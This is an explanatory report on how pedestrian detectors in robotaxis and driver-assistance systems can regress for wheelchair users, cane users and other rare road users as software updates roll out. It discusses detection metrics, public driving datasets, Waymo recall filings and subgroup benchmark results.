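# Keeping pedestrian detection in self-driving cars reliable for wheelchair users, cane users and other unusual road users as the software is updated

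## How a self-driving car finds a pedestrian and why its software keeps changing

A self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates using software that works out from sensor data what is around the car. The pedestrian detection part of this software finds people on foot and people using a mobility aid (a wheelchair, mobility scooter, walker, crutch or cane). Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a driver, depend on it entirely. Driver-assistance systems also steer and brake, but a human driver keeps watch and can respond if the software misses someone. In both cases, engineers train the software on examples instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like, and they keep releasing new versions after the cars are on the road. People who use mobility aids are rare in those examples, and a new version that detects pedestrians better overall can do worse at detecting them.

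### From the kerb to the brake

A woman in a manual wheelchair rolls off the kerb at a crossing without traffic lights. A robotaxi is 40 metres away, travelling at 40 km/h, or about 11 metres a second. If it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 21 metres to stop. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.7 seconds, for the software to detect her and start slowing the car. An emergency stop would allow about one more second.

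Most robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar, though Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone. Cameras give colour and fine detail but don't measure distance directly. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, typically refreshed about ten times a second. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It measures speed well and works in rain and fog, but gives only a coarse outline. The woman is slightly harder for all these sensors to detect because she sits lower than a standing adult, so the bonnet of a parked car hides more of her, and the spokes and thin tubing of her wheelchair return few lidar points.

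The detector turns this data into a list of objects. Each entry has a box giving the object's position and size, usually a class such as pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers set a threshold, and the later stages ignore any object that scores below it. The detector can therefore miss the woman, or it can find her but misclassify her, for instance as a cyclist. As a backup, some systems add class-agnostic detection, which registers that something occupies a patch of road without identifying it.

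Tracking then links the boxes from frame to frame, so that separate detections become one object with a speed and a heading. This also keeps the software from losing a person whose box is missing for a frame or two. Prediction estimates where each tracked object could be over the next few seconds. The object's class matters because the software predicts different movements for a cyclist than for a pedestrian. Planning uses these predictions to choose the car's path and speed.

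A crash or near miss alone does not show an outside observer which stage went wrong. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US robotaxi business, had 16 known collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. It later reported them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In that filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company attributed the collisions to how the software had detected the object or how it had responded to the detection, two faults that need different repairs.

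End-to-end models blur the stages further. One large neural network takes in sensor data and puts out a driving path, and engineers train the whole network together, largely on recordings of human driving. Tesla and the British company Wayve both build their systems this way. This design avoids losing information between stages, so a hesitant push on a wheel rim can affect the braking without first being reduced to a box and a class. But the system is harder to check. With separate stages, a tester can read the detector's list and see whether the woman is on it. An end-to-end network may have no such list unless its engineers add one as an extra output. Without one, the tester can only watch what the car does.

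### Counting what a detector finds

Suppose a set of recorded scenes contains ten pedestrians. A detector reports twelve, of which eight are real and four are false. Its detection rate is the share of actual pedestrians that it finds, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Research papers call this recall, but in the car industry a recall is the legal procedure for correcting a safety defect. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, here 8 out of 12, or 67%.

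Either number is easy to improve by making the other worse. Lowering the confidence threshold makes the detector find more people but also raise more false alarms, each of which may make the car brake for nothing. Average precision (AP) scores the detector across all thresholds. If the twelve reports are ranked from most to least confident, and the correct ones are in places 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12, then the precision up to each correct report is 1 for the first four, followed by 5/6, 6/7, 7/9 and 8/12. AP is the sum of these values divided by ten, the number of people present, so the two people never found count as zero. The result is 0.71, or 71 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Benchmarks smooth the calculation in slightly different ways, so AP scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

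Scoring a detector requires a rule for when its report matches a person. The usual rule is box overlap, which is the area shared by the detector's box and a human annotator's box, divided by the total area the two cover together. Many benchmarks require an overlap of at least 0.5. A mobility aid can distort this measure in a way that a pair of legs does not. If the annotator's box contains a woman and her wheelchair and measures 120 by 140 pixels, and the detector's box contains only her upper body and measures 60 by 90, lying wholly inside the first, the overlap is 5,400 divided by 16,800, or 0.32. The scoring program records both a miss and a false report, although the detector found a person in roughly the right place. The car's planning software might still have braked properly for her, or it might have left too little room for her footrests.

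### Why a fix in one place changes behaviour in others

A detector learns from labelled examples. Annotators draw a box around each object in recorded camera images and lidar sweeps and give it a class. A neural network, whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights, produces its own boxes for the same scenes. The training program measures how far these are from the annotators' boxes and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection.

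Training reduces the total error across all the examples. If one labelled pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, wheelchair users have roughly a thousandth of the influence on the network's weights, unless engineers deliberately give them more. The total error can therefore become very low while the network is still poor at detecting wheelchair users.

The network also uses shared weights to recognize different kinds of pedestrians, so engineers cannot isolate what it has learned about wheelchairs while they work on something else. If a company finds that its cars are slow to detect people under umbrellas, adds several thousand umbrella pictures and retrains, the new network will differ from the old one throughout, though only slightly in most places. Even training twice on identical data, starting from different random weights, produces networks that give different results in some cases.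 Engineers can limit unintended changes by freezing part of the network or training it to match the old network's outputs, but they cannot rule them out.

An update can raise the overall detection rate while making the software worse at detecting wheelchair users. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 pedestrians, ten of them in wheelchairs, the old version finds 900 people, including nine of the ten wheelchair users. The new version finds 920, including only six of the ten. The overall rate rises from 90% to 92%, but the rate for wheelchair users falls from 90% to 60%. An engineer who looks only at the overall rate will miss the decline and approve the update.

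A change to one stage of the software can also cause errors in another. Waymo's cars had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature caused no trouble around school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. The feature itself had not changed, but the software in a car that had stopped for a school bus could now calculate that the car was impeding the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and of no collisions. A changed prediction of how a wheelchair user will move would reach the planning stage in the same way.

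### Sending a release to the fleet

An over-the-air update is new software that a car receives through a mobile network or Wi-Fi, without a visit to a workshop. Each version sent this way is a release. A robotaxi operator usually controls the whole process because it owns the cars. A maker of driver-assistance systems sends its releases to cars owned by customers. They may install a release promptly or leave it for weeks, so several versions are on the road at the same time.

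Even an operator that owns all its cars updates them in stages. Waymo's correction for gates and chains, dated 7 November 2024, took 49 days to reach the whole fleet, and the last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during that period. The school-bus correction took 12 days in November 2025. An update to address cars driving at speed into freeway construction zones took 13 days, from 16 to 29 June 2026 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Updating in stages is a sensible precaution because it exposes only a few cars to a new fault at first, but it also means that a fleet often runs two versions of the software at once.

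It is harder to establish how often new software is released. Waymo described its school-bus correction as a hotfix "outside of the normal software release cadence", so it has a regular schedule, but the filing doesn't give the interval. There is even less public evidence for Tesla. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026) relays a post from October about a new version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driving software, whose notes were the same as those of the previous version. The site guesses that the update fixed bugs. An owner could not tell from the notes what had changed, including whether the car now responded differently to a person with a walker.

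The reasons for updating are easier to see, at least where a fault has led to a safety recall. A software recall often means another update rather than a trip to a garage. Besides its recalls over gates, school buses and construction zones, Waymo reported one in May 2026 for cars that could slow down and then drive into standing water, which affected up to 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Companies also release updates to open new cities and new kinds of road, to support new sensors, and to improve driving. One release usually serves several purposes. The June update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority over other freeway hazards, reduced the car's speed near them and changed the response to emergency vehicles. When behaviour shifts after a release like that, it takes investigation to find which change caused it.

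The fleets receiving these releases are growing fast. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Two recalls in November each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently every car it had (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Tesla's robotaxi fleet is harder to count. *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the state register in Texas, Tesla's main market, listed 1,507 driverless Teslas and 1,321 Waymo cars in mid-November, but warns that a registered car may not yet be carrying passengers. Waymo has driven much further, with a total above 200 million autonomous miles when Tesla announced in December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous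 Miles*, notes that Tesla did not make clear whether its figure includes supervised driving. Amazon's Zoox and China's Baidu also run robotaxi services, and Wayve develops software for other companies' cars.

Tesla counted 1.48 million active subscriptions to FSD, its driver-assistance system, in the second quarter of 2026. By the third quarter there were 1.74 million, up 67% in a year, according to 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, an article for the Chinese company Tencent's news service. That is several hundred times the size of any robotaxi fleet in the United States, and each car has a human driver who is supposed to catch the system's errors.

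Fleet size matters because cars on the same release share the same weaknesses. A human driver who tends to overlook wheelchair users endangers the people on that driver's own routes, but a release with the same weakness reaches every street the fleet serves within a couple of weeks.

### Cases someone chose and cases nobody chose

Before a release goes out, engineers run it through laboratory tests, meaning any tests whose cases the tester picked in advance, whether from a benchmark dataset, in a simulation or on a closed track. The tester knows exactly who was present, so they can tell when the software missed someone. They can also test the old and new releases on the identical scene, and repeatedly roll a dummy in a wheelchair out from behind a van without risk to anyone. But the results hold only for the cases and the release tested. If no case includes a person who propels a wheelchair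 backwards with one foot, even a perfect score doesn't show whether the software would detect that person.

On 6 November 2026, after eight incidents in five weeks, Waymo updated its software to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. Three days later, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, three of its cars drove into lanes that construction crews had closed off with cones. Earlier rollouts had taken about two weeks, so it is unclear whether those cars had the new version. Rivers reports that Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide while it worked on the problem.

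Evidence from the road has its own weaknesses. Nobody independently records which pedestrians were present, so one whom the detector missed and the car didn't hit may leave no trace in the records. The evidence also goes out of date as the software changes. Waymo's August 2025 release was in wide use from mid-September until its successor replaced it between 5 and 17 November, roughly two months later. A fault around school buses showed up in that time because the cars met school buses every weekday. The fleet may meet a much less common kind of pedestrian only a handful of times in two months, and by the time anyone has studied those encounters, the cars are running different software.

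## Listing the road users to cover and how often a car meets them

Testing whether a release detects unusual pedestrians first requires a list of who they are, because testers can only include people they have thought of. "Wheelchair users and cane users" is too short a list, because people within each group look and move very differently from one another.

### Appearance, movement and novelty

Most people in a detector's training examples are standing adults with two visible legs. A wheelchair user's head is at about the height of a standing child's, and the frame and wheels hide the outline of the legs. A long robe, a mascot costume or a mattress carried across the body also breaks up the usual shape. A cane user, by contrast, looks like any other pedestrian except for the cane. On a camera that spreads a 70-degree view over 1,600 pixels, a cane two centimetres thick is about half a pixel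 wide at 40 metres. The detector will probably find the person, but the image contains little to show that they are blind and may not have noticed the car.

Wheelchairs also vary more than a single list entry suggests. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) sorts manual chairs into five subtypes: standard chairs, sports chairs whose wheels lean inward at the top, transport chairs with small rear wheels that someone else has to push, chairs that tilt or recline, and extra-wide chairs for heavier people. Powered chairs add batteries and a joystick, and the largest are about 1.5 metres long. A person lying back in a reclining chair has almost none of the upright shape that a detector learns from people on foot.

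Some people are hard to predict because of how they move. A wheelchair user who pushes themselves backwards with a foot faces away from where they are going, so software that infers direction from the way a body faces would predict the opposite direction. A blind pedestrian sweeps a white cane from side to side, and its tip may enter the road before they do. Someone with a walker may stop halfway across the road to rest. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset of people with mobility aids, has separate categories for walker users who are walking and resting.

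Other road users are difficult to detect because they are new. Someone riding an electric scooter stands like a pedestrian but moves as fast as a cyclist. Riders of single-wheel boards do the same on an even smaller vehicle. Manufacturers also keep releasing new wheelchair designs, including some that raise the seat to standing height. The list should include pavement delivery robots, even though nobody rides them, because engineers need to know whether the detector can distinguish them from people sitting low in wheelchairs or similar devices.

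### What the public datasets label

Annotators can only use the classes that a dataset's makers give them. If annotators label wheelchair users simply as pedestrians, a tester cannot later use the labels to count wheelchair users separately.

Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, released 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore with 23 classes of object, seven of them for people on or near the road. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, still count it among the most widely used driving datasets. A data card that summarises it, *NuScenes Dataset*, gives these numbers of labelled boxes:

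| nuScenes class | Boxes | In the detection benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | Pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | Pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | Pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | Left out |
| Police officer | 727 | Pedestrian |
| Wheelchair | 503 | Left out |
| Personal mobility device | 395 | Left out |

Wheelchairs account for about one in 440 of these boxes, and the 503 wheelchair boxes show far fewer than 503 people. The annotators labelled two frames a second in 20-second scenes, so one person in view throughout fills 40 boxes, and all 503 could come from as few as 13 people. The encounter is a more useful unit for judging a detector. An encounter is one occasion on which a car meets one person, however many frames it fills.

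The last column of the table matters even more. To set up the benchmark on which researchers compare detectors, Caesar and colleagues merged similar classes and dropped any that still had fewer than 10,000 boxes. They merged children and police officers into the pedestrian class but dropped wheelchair users, so a detector can miss every wheelchair user without lowering its score. Detecting them may even lower the score, because a pedestrian detection counts as false where the benchmark has no pedestrian. In *SemLT3D*, Vo, Vo and colleagues (2026) object that the merged pedestrian class hides differences in behaviour that matter for safety, such as those between a child and a construction worker. They also list strollers among the merged classes, but the benchmark's own table leaves strollers out.

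Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) complained in *Argoverse 2* that nobody could evaluate stroller or wheelchair detection on the datasets of the time. For their own dataset, from the now defunct company Argo AI, they chose 1,000 scenes from six US cities, partly for the under-represented objects in them. They used 30 classes, 26 of which have at least 6,000 boxes, but their paper shows the size of each class only as a bar on a chart. If wheelchairs are among the 26, as the complaint implies, Argoverse 2 has at least 12 times as many wheelchair boxes as nuScenes. The increase in the number of different wheelchair users could be much smaller, because annotators labelled ten frames a second, and 40 people each in view for a whole 15-second scene would supply 6,000 boxes. The first *Argoverse* (2019) had defined a pedestrian as a person not driving or riding in or on a vehicle, which left each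 annotator to decide whether a wheelchair is a vehicle.

The Waymo Open Dataset, which Waymo publishes for researchers, has the most boxes of the three datasets and the coarsest classes. When Caesar and colleagues compared it with their own dataset, nuScenes, it had about 12 million boxes in four classes: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. A wheelchair user can only be labelled as a pedestrian or left unlabelled. A cane user is labelled as an ordinary pedestrian in Waymo's dataset and as an ordinary adult in nuScenes. Waymo trains its cars on private data and may well use finer classes there, but outsiders can't check.

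Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the missing information by hand. For *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, they labelled some 90,000 people in six camera datasets by age, skin tone, means of transport and other attributes. They found wheelchair users and riders of personal mobility devices "extremely underrepresented". They could label only people who appeared large enough in the image, about a fifth of the half million available, so their finding doesn't cover more distant pedestrians. Even among these larger figures, when five annotators labelled the same people, the rate of disagreement about how a person was travelling ranged from 2% in one dataset to 12% in another. Errors at that rate could outnumber the real members of a group that makes up well under 1% of the people.

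Several smaller datasets concentrate on people the large ones leave out, but none shows the street as a car's sensors would record it. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (Sharma, Hade and Tian, 2022) introduces the BG Vulnerable Pedestrian set, which contains 2,000 pictures from the web. It has 942 boxes for people with a disability, but wheelchairs, walkers, scooters, crutches and canes all share that one class, so a tester cannot tell whether a detector fails on canes or on wheelchairs. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (Ni, Kühnel and Jiang, 2025) presents 11,196 thermal images with separate classes for people with wheelchairs, wheeled walkers, crutches, white canes and walking sticks, and for people with luggage, strollers, trolleys or dogs. But Ni, Kühnel and Jiang filmed from poles at an intersection,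 because they wanted to give slow walkers a longer green light, and people without any restriction heavily outnumber the rest.

Ahmed and colleagues built their Wheelchair Configuration Image Dataset to help an automated vehicle prepare its ramp for a passenger. It contains 467 photographs, 354 of manual chairs and 113 of powered ones, all reserved for evaluation. They left out 116 candidate photographs of children, so the dataset cannot be used to test for children in wheelchairs. They also discarded 75 images from *PMMA* because their annotators judged the chairs to be powered, while *PMMA* describes its wheelchairs as self-propelled. Anyone combining these small datasets into a larger one will keep finding mismatches like this.

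None of these counts shows how often a car meets a wheelchair user, because the makers picked their scenes and pictures by hand. For a rough comparison, *Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA* (Kraemer and Benton, 2015) uses a figure from census surveys of 25.5 million person-years of wheelchair use over seven years, or about 3.6 million people at any one time. That is a little over 1% of the US population, roughly five times the wheelchair share of the nuScenes boxes. Part of the gap may exist because many people use a wheelchair mostly indoors, so cars meet them less often. Robotaxi companies could measure the rate from their own logs, but none seems to have published it.

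### How rarities multiply

Testers usually want to know how a detector handles the dangerous cases, which combine several difficulties, such as a wheelchair user at night who is partly hidden by a parked car. *X World Accessibility Vision and Autonomy Meet* (2021), which introduced a simulated dataset of pedestrians with disabilities, calls this "combinatorial rarity".

nuScenes has few examples of wheelchair users in any particular combination of conditions. It contains 503 wheelchair boxes, and 11.6% of its labelled frames were recorded at night, so about 58 of the boxes would be from night scenes if they were spread evenly. If one pedestrian in five is partly hidden, about 12 of those boxes would show a partly hidden wheelchair user. That is equivalent to six seconds of one person crossing one road, and the tester still has to divide the boxes between training and testing.

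This calculation treats the three conditions as independent, so it assumes that wheelchair users are out at night, and hidden from view, as often as everyone else. Both assumptions are unlikely to hold, because poor lighting and broken pavements may keep some wheelchair users at home after dark, and parked cars hide them more often because they sit lower. If only 5% of the wheelchair boxes were from night scenes but half of those were partly hidden, the answer would be 13, almost the same number but for quite different reasons. Avoiding the independence assumption requires counting the people who meet all three conditions, which in turn requires reliable labels for each one. When Ahmed and colleagues had 102 photographs labelled twice, the two labels for how much of the wheelchair was hidden agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

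The boxes are also not independent, since one person can appear in many of them. If the 503 boxes came from 30 people, we would expect three or four of those people to appear at night, and fewer than one to appear both at night and partly hidden. The dataset might then contain a dozen boxes with that combination, all of the same person, or quite possibly none.

The same multiplication starts from a much bigger number on the road. If each car in a fleet of 4,000, about the size of Waymo's in October 2026, meets 500 pedestrians a day and one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, the fleet would have 4,000 encounters with wheelchair users every day. With the same shares for night and partial hiding, about 93 of them would involve a partly hidden wheelchair user in the dark. That is about one every 15 minutes, for a case that fills six seconds of a leading dataset.

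If one wheelchair user in a thousand moves backwards by pushing with their feet, the fleet would meet such a person, at night and partly hidden, about once every 11 days, or five or six times in the two months that a release might last. A great many other combinations are just as unusual, and the fleet will meet some of them every day. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of object or event that are each rare but together common. No engineer can prepare for each combination separately.

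### Deaths on roads with human drivers

Human drivers kill wheelchair users at a higher rate than other pedestrians. The best estimate comes from Kraemer and Benton and covers the United States from 2006 to 2012. No later national figure seems to have replaced it, and Ni and colleagues still quoted it in 2025.

No single source listed all the deaths, so Kraemer and Benton used capture–recapture, a method biologists developed for counting animals. They took their first list, of 185 deaths of pedestrians in wheelchairs, from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, NHTSA's database of fatal crashes, which relies on police reports. Their second list, from a search of newspaper stories, had 107 deaths, of which 37 were also on the first. The first list therefore contained about 35% of the deaths found in newspapers and presumably about 35% of all such deaths, which makes the total 185 × 107 /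 37, or 535. A correction for small samples lowers this to 528, with a 95% confidence interval from 409 to 647.

That is 2.07 deaths a year for every 100,000 wheelchair users, 36% higher than the 1.52 for the general population. The excess was entirely among men. Men in wheelchairs had a rate of 3.95, against 2.15 for men in general. Women in wheelchairs had a slightly lower rate than other women, though the difference could be chance. These rates are per person, not per crossing. If wheelchair users cross fewer roads than other people, each crossing is more dangerous for them than the 36% suggests.

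Nearly 5,000 pedestrians a year died on US roads in the period the study covers, and between 1% and 2% of them were wheelchair users. The study therefore contradicts the headline of the press release from the authors' university, Georgetown University Medical Center, which reads *Majority of Car-Pedestrian Deaths Happen to Those in Wheelchairs, Often at Intersections*.

The circumstances of the deaths are as useful for writing test cases as the rate. Of the 252 deaths that Kraemer and Benton could examine in detail, 47.6% happened at intersections and 47.6% happened in the dark. Nearly half of the people killed at intersections were in a crosswalk. In 146 (76%) of the 191 crashes with information on the driver's response, there was no sign that the driver had braked or swerved. This is consistent with drivers seeing the person too late or not at all, and Kraemer notes in the press release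 that earlier research had suggested wheelchair users are less conspicuous because of their speed, location and height. But it doesn't prove that explanation, because the study has no matching figure for pedestrians on foot, whom drivers may also hit without braking.

The newspaper search also showed why police records undercount these deaths. It found 70 that the police-based list had missed. Kraemer and Benton then found 67 of the 70 in the full database, recorded as ordinary pedestrian deaths with no mention of a wheelchair. Police records can also omit injuries entirely. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* compared NHTSA's police-reported data with hospital data and found that the police figures undercount non-fatal pedestrian injuries by about 16%.

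The undercount makes it hard to compare robotaxis with human drivers. A robotaxi's cameras record whether the person it hit was in a wheelchair. If police note this in only about a third of deaths caused by human drivers, comparing official figures directly would make robotaxis look up to three times worse than they are.

### Devices that arrive after the list

The nuScenes team recorded its scenes in 2017 and 2018, just as shared electric scooters were arriving in American cities. The dataset's class for personal mobility devices has 395 boxes, the fewest of any class for people. Nobody could have labelled enough scooter riders in 2017, because there were hardly any to film. By 2025 these devices were an obvious category to include, and *Mixed Signals* (2025), a newer driving dataset, has a class for electric scooters, hoverboards and segways.

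A list can stay useful for longer if it describes people by what a sensor can measure as well as by the device they use: the height of the head above the road, the speed, the share of the body in view, and whether the person faces the way they are going. An entry for someone standing upright and moving at 25 km/h would have covered scooter riders before there were many of them. It would not have covered scooters left lying across the pavement, which force wheelchair users into the road at places where engineers have not tested for them. The people who choose the measurements still work from the streets they know. The list therefore needs a date and someone responsible for revising it, because engineers will test each release against the version they had when they planned the tests.

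## Measuring how well detectors find people with wheelchairs and canes

A subgroup test scores a detector separately for each kind of road user instead of over all pedestrians together. It requires images or lidar sweeps labelled with each person's mobility aid, which large driving datasets mostly lack. Researchers have therefore run such tests on simulated streets, staged recordings and Argoverse 2, which has a wheelchair class. Detectors trained on few examples of wheelchairs did badly on wheelchair users. The results for cane users look contradictory because, when a detector labels a cane user as an ordinary pedestrian, some tests count that person as found and others as missed.

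### Detection rates by mobility aid

The simplest design uses a detector with one class for all people. In *DiverSim*, Iñiguez de Gordoa, Hormaetxea and colleagues (2025) built a simulator of city streets whose pedestrians walk unaided or use a wheelchair, white cane, walking stick or crutches. They generated 1,000 images of a crosswalk in sunny weather, seen from the front camera of a stationary car, and balanced the aids, sexes and ethnic groups. They then ran the images through YOLOv5s, a small, fast detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

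YOLOv5s found 70.9% of the people without a mobility aid, 74.2% of those with white canes, 72.5% of those with crutches and 68.8% of those with walking sticks. It found only 51.3% of the wheelchair users, so it missed them 1.7 times as often as people without an aid. Iñiguez de Gordoa and colleagues suggest that this is because the COCO dataset contains few wheelchair users and because a seated person differs in height and posture from someone walking.

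These rates apply only to people fairly close to the camera. The simulator labels everyone in view, including people so distant or hidden that a human annotator would overlook them, so the team left out boxes smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. They don't report how many people each group contained, so the three-point difference between white cane users and people without an aid may be due to chance, though that is less likely for a difference of 20 points.

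A bigger worry is that YOLOv5s was trained on photographs but tested on images from a game engine. Iñiguez de Gordoa and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, which may be one reason about six in ten of the model's detections were false. Some of those false detections could also be wheelchair users whom the model found but boxed without the chair. The paper doesn't specify whether the simulator's boxes include the wheelchair, so the true gap could be smaller than 20 points.

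### When a detector finds the person but gets the label wrong

The *PMMA* experiment used real images and gave very different results. Researchers at Polytechnique Montréal filmed people in a car park and sorted them into nine classes, including plain pedestrians, cane users, walker users and people propelling their own wheelchairs. They trained seven detectors on about 22,000 of the 28,000 images and tested them on 5,156 others. The scores are AP averaged over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, so a detector loses points for a loosely drawn box as well as for a missed person.

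YOLOX, which had the best overall score, reached 72.2 for wheelchair users, 44.1 for plain pedestrians and 8.8 for cane users. None of the seven detectors scored above 14.0 for cane users. Together with the simulated test, these results seem to suggest that wheelchair users are easy to detect and cane users are almost impossible to detect.

Most of the low cane score probably comes from wrong labels. According to *PMMA*, all seven detectors often confused cane users with plain pedestrians, presumably because a cane is so thin. Suppose a detector draws a good box around each of 100 plain pedestrians and 100 cane users, but labels 80 of the cane users as plain pedestrians. Its detection rate for the cane class is 20%, although it has missed nobody. Its precision for the pedestrian class is 56%, because only 100 of the 180 people it labels as plain pedestrians are correctly labeled. Such errors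 may partly explain why plain pedestrians scored only 44.1.

The result from YOLOv5s supports this reading. It was scored with a single class for people, so confusing cane users with people without canes did not count as an error, and it found cane users about as often as everyone else. Confirming this for the Montréal images would require merging the two classes and scoring the detectors again. The difference between missing a cane user and misclassifying one matters on the road because a car can still brake for a cane user it classifies as an ordinary pedestrian, even if it then predicts the wrong behaviour.

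The high wheelchair score needs more caution. The people in the recordings were graduate students who did not normally use mobility aids. They acted out scenes with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, swapping aids during each session. The camera filmed them from the top of a four-metre pole, whereas a car's camera would film people from bonnet height, often behind parked vehicles. The team made all three recordings on one day, and the same few wheelchairs appear in both the training and test images.

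The tracking results suggest how much this familiarity helped. The best tracking score for cane users was above 60 out of 100 on test images from a recording that was also used for training, but every method scored below 10 on the remaining images, which came from a recording not used for training. The detectors may have partly learned which students carried canes, for instance by their clothes, and been unable to recognise a cane on anyone else.

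Even so, the Montréal result is not a fluke. Sharma and colleagues trained five detectors on their 2,000 web pictures, and all five scored highest on the class for people with a disability. YOLOX scored 68.0 for that class and 47.8 for adults whom the annotators considered neither elderly nor disabled. Sharma and colleagues think the regular shapes of wheelchairs and other aids helped. The disability class also had somewhat of an advantage because it covers every kind of aid. A detector loses no points for mistaking a cane user for a wheelchair user, but it does for mistaking an elderly person for a younger one. People with a disability also accounted for 16% of the boxes in those pictures, compared with a fraction of 1% in a typical driving dataset. A wheelchair is large and distinctive, and a detector trained on many examples seen from a clear angle can recognise one well.

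### Wheelchairs that differ from those in training

Training a detector on many wheelchairs helps less if the ones it later encounters look different. *X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) tested this by adding 28 digital models of wheelchairs and canes to a widely used driving simulator. Its dataset has 72,000 images with about 225,000 pedestrians, of whom 18,803 use wheelchairs and 25,575 use canes. The detector, Mask R-CNN, traces the outline of each object instead of drawing a box, so its scores are not comparable with those from Montréal.

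After training on COCO alone, the detector scored 30.2 for people without an aid, 36.0 for cane users and 8.9 for wheelchair users. A version trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, scored 1.2 for wheelchair users. Zhang and colleagues then trained the COCO version further on their own simulated images, which raised the scores to 62.8 for people without an aid, 47.4 for cane users and 31.3 for wheelchair users. The score for wheelchair users rose proportionally more than the score for people without an aid, but it was still only half as high, and the gap between the two widened from 21 to 32 points.

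The detector in this experiment had a single class for people, so mistaking one kind of pedestrian for another could not lower the scores. Part of the gap may arise because wheelchair users are inherently harder to detect, since the chair's frame and wheels break up a seated person's outline.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on eight classes, including separate ones for wheelchair users, cane users, wheelchairs and canes, and held some designs back for the test. In simulated towns it had not seen, the detector scored 38.0 on wheelchair users whose chairs were of familiar designs and 26.0 when the designs were new. Unfamiliar weather made almost no difference (37.3), and the new designs hardly affected the scores for other pedestrians. The drop on new designs is a serious weakness in a detector that will stay in use while manufacturers bring out new chairs.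 It also makes the high Montréal score less reassuring, because a test that reuses the training wheelchairs cannot reveal the problem.

Simulated results are more credible when real images give the same ranking. Zhang and colleagues collected 383 real images, mostly from YouTube videos, showing 264 wheelchair users and 209 cane users. The COCO-trained detector scored 48.8 on people without an aid and 22.5 on wheelchair users, again about a twofold gap. It scored highest on cane users, at 69.0, but the videos tend to show them alone in the middle of the picture, which may make them easier to detect.

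Finding the cane itself is much harder than finding the person holding it. In the eight-class experiment, the cane class scored below 1 in every test, even though the training images contained thousands of canes. Ohn-Bar's poster *FRR* (2023) reports a best score of about 8% in a public competition his group later ran. But the separate class for cane users in the eight-class experiment scored 52 to 55, compared with about 65 for people without an aid, so the detector could often recognise a cane user without being able to trace the cane.

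### Wheelchairs in lidar data

All the experiments so far used cameras. The Argoverse 2 benchmark is a useful complement because researchers often use it to test detectors that work from lidar alone, on recordings from real streets. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection*, report AP for two new detectors and eight earlier ones in each of 26 classes. Six of the ten are enough to show the pattern:

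| Detector | All 26 classes | Pedestrian | Stroller | Wheelchair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 22.0 | 46.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| FSDv2 | 37.6 | 70.5 | 32.5 | 17.1 |
| SAFDNet | 39.7 | 70.7 | 31.1 | 1.4 |
| LION | 41.5 | 73.9 | 49.5 | 8.7 |
| VDM | 42.3 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 10.3 |
| VDM-OD | 42.6 | 75.9 | 39.5 | 7.8 |

CenterPoint, a common baseline, scored 46.5 for pedestrians and 0.5 for wheelchairs. The two new detectors, VDM and VDM-OD, scored about 75 for pedestrians but only 10.3 and 7.8 for wheelchairs. FSDv2, an earlier detector that does worse on pedestrians, had the best wheelchair score, 17.1. LION scored 31.4 for dogs, more than three times its score for wheelchairs.

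CenterPoint may have detected more wheelchair users than its wheelchair score of 0.5 suggests. As with the canes in Montréal, a detector that reports a pedestrian where the annotators marked a wheelchair gets no credit in the wheelchair class. The scores don't show how often this happened. They also vary erratically. FSDv2 and SAFDNet score almost the same on pedestrians, yet one scores twelve times as much as the other on wheelchairs. Differences in design may explain some of that gap, but we would also expect it if the test recordings contained only a few wheelchair users.

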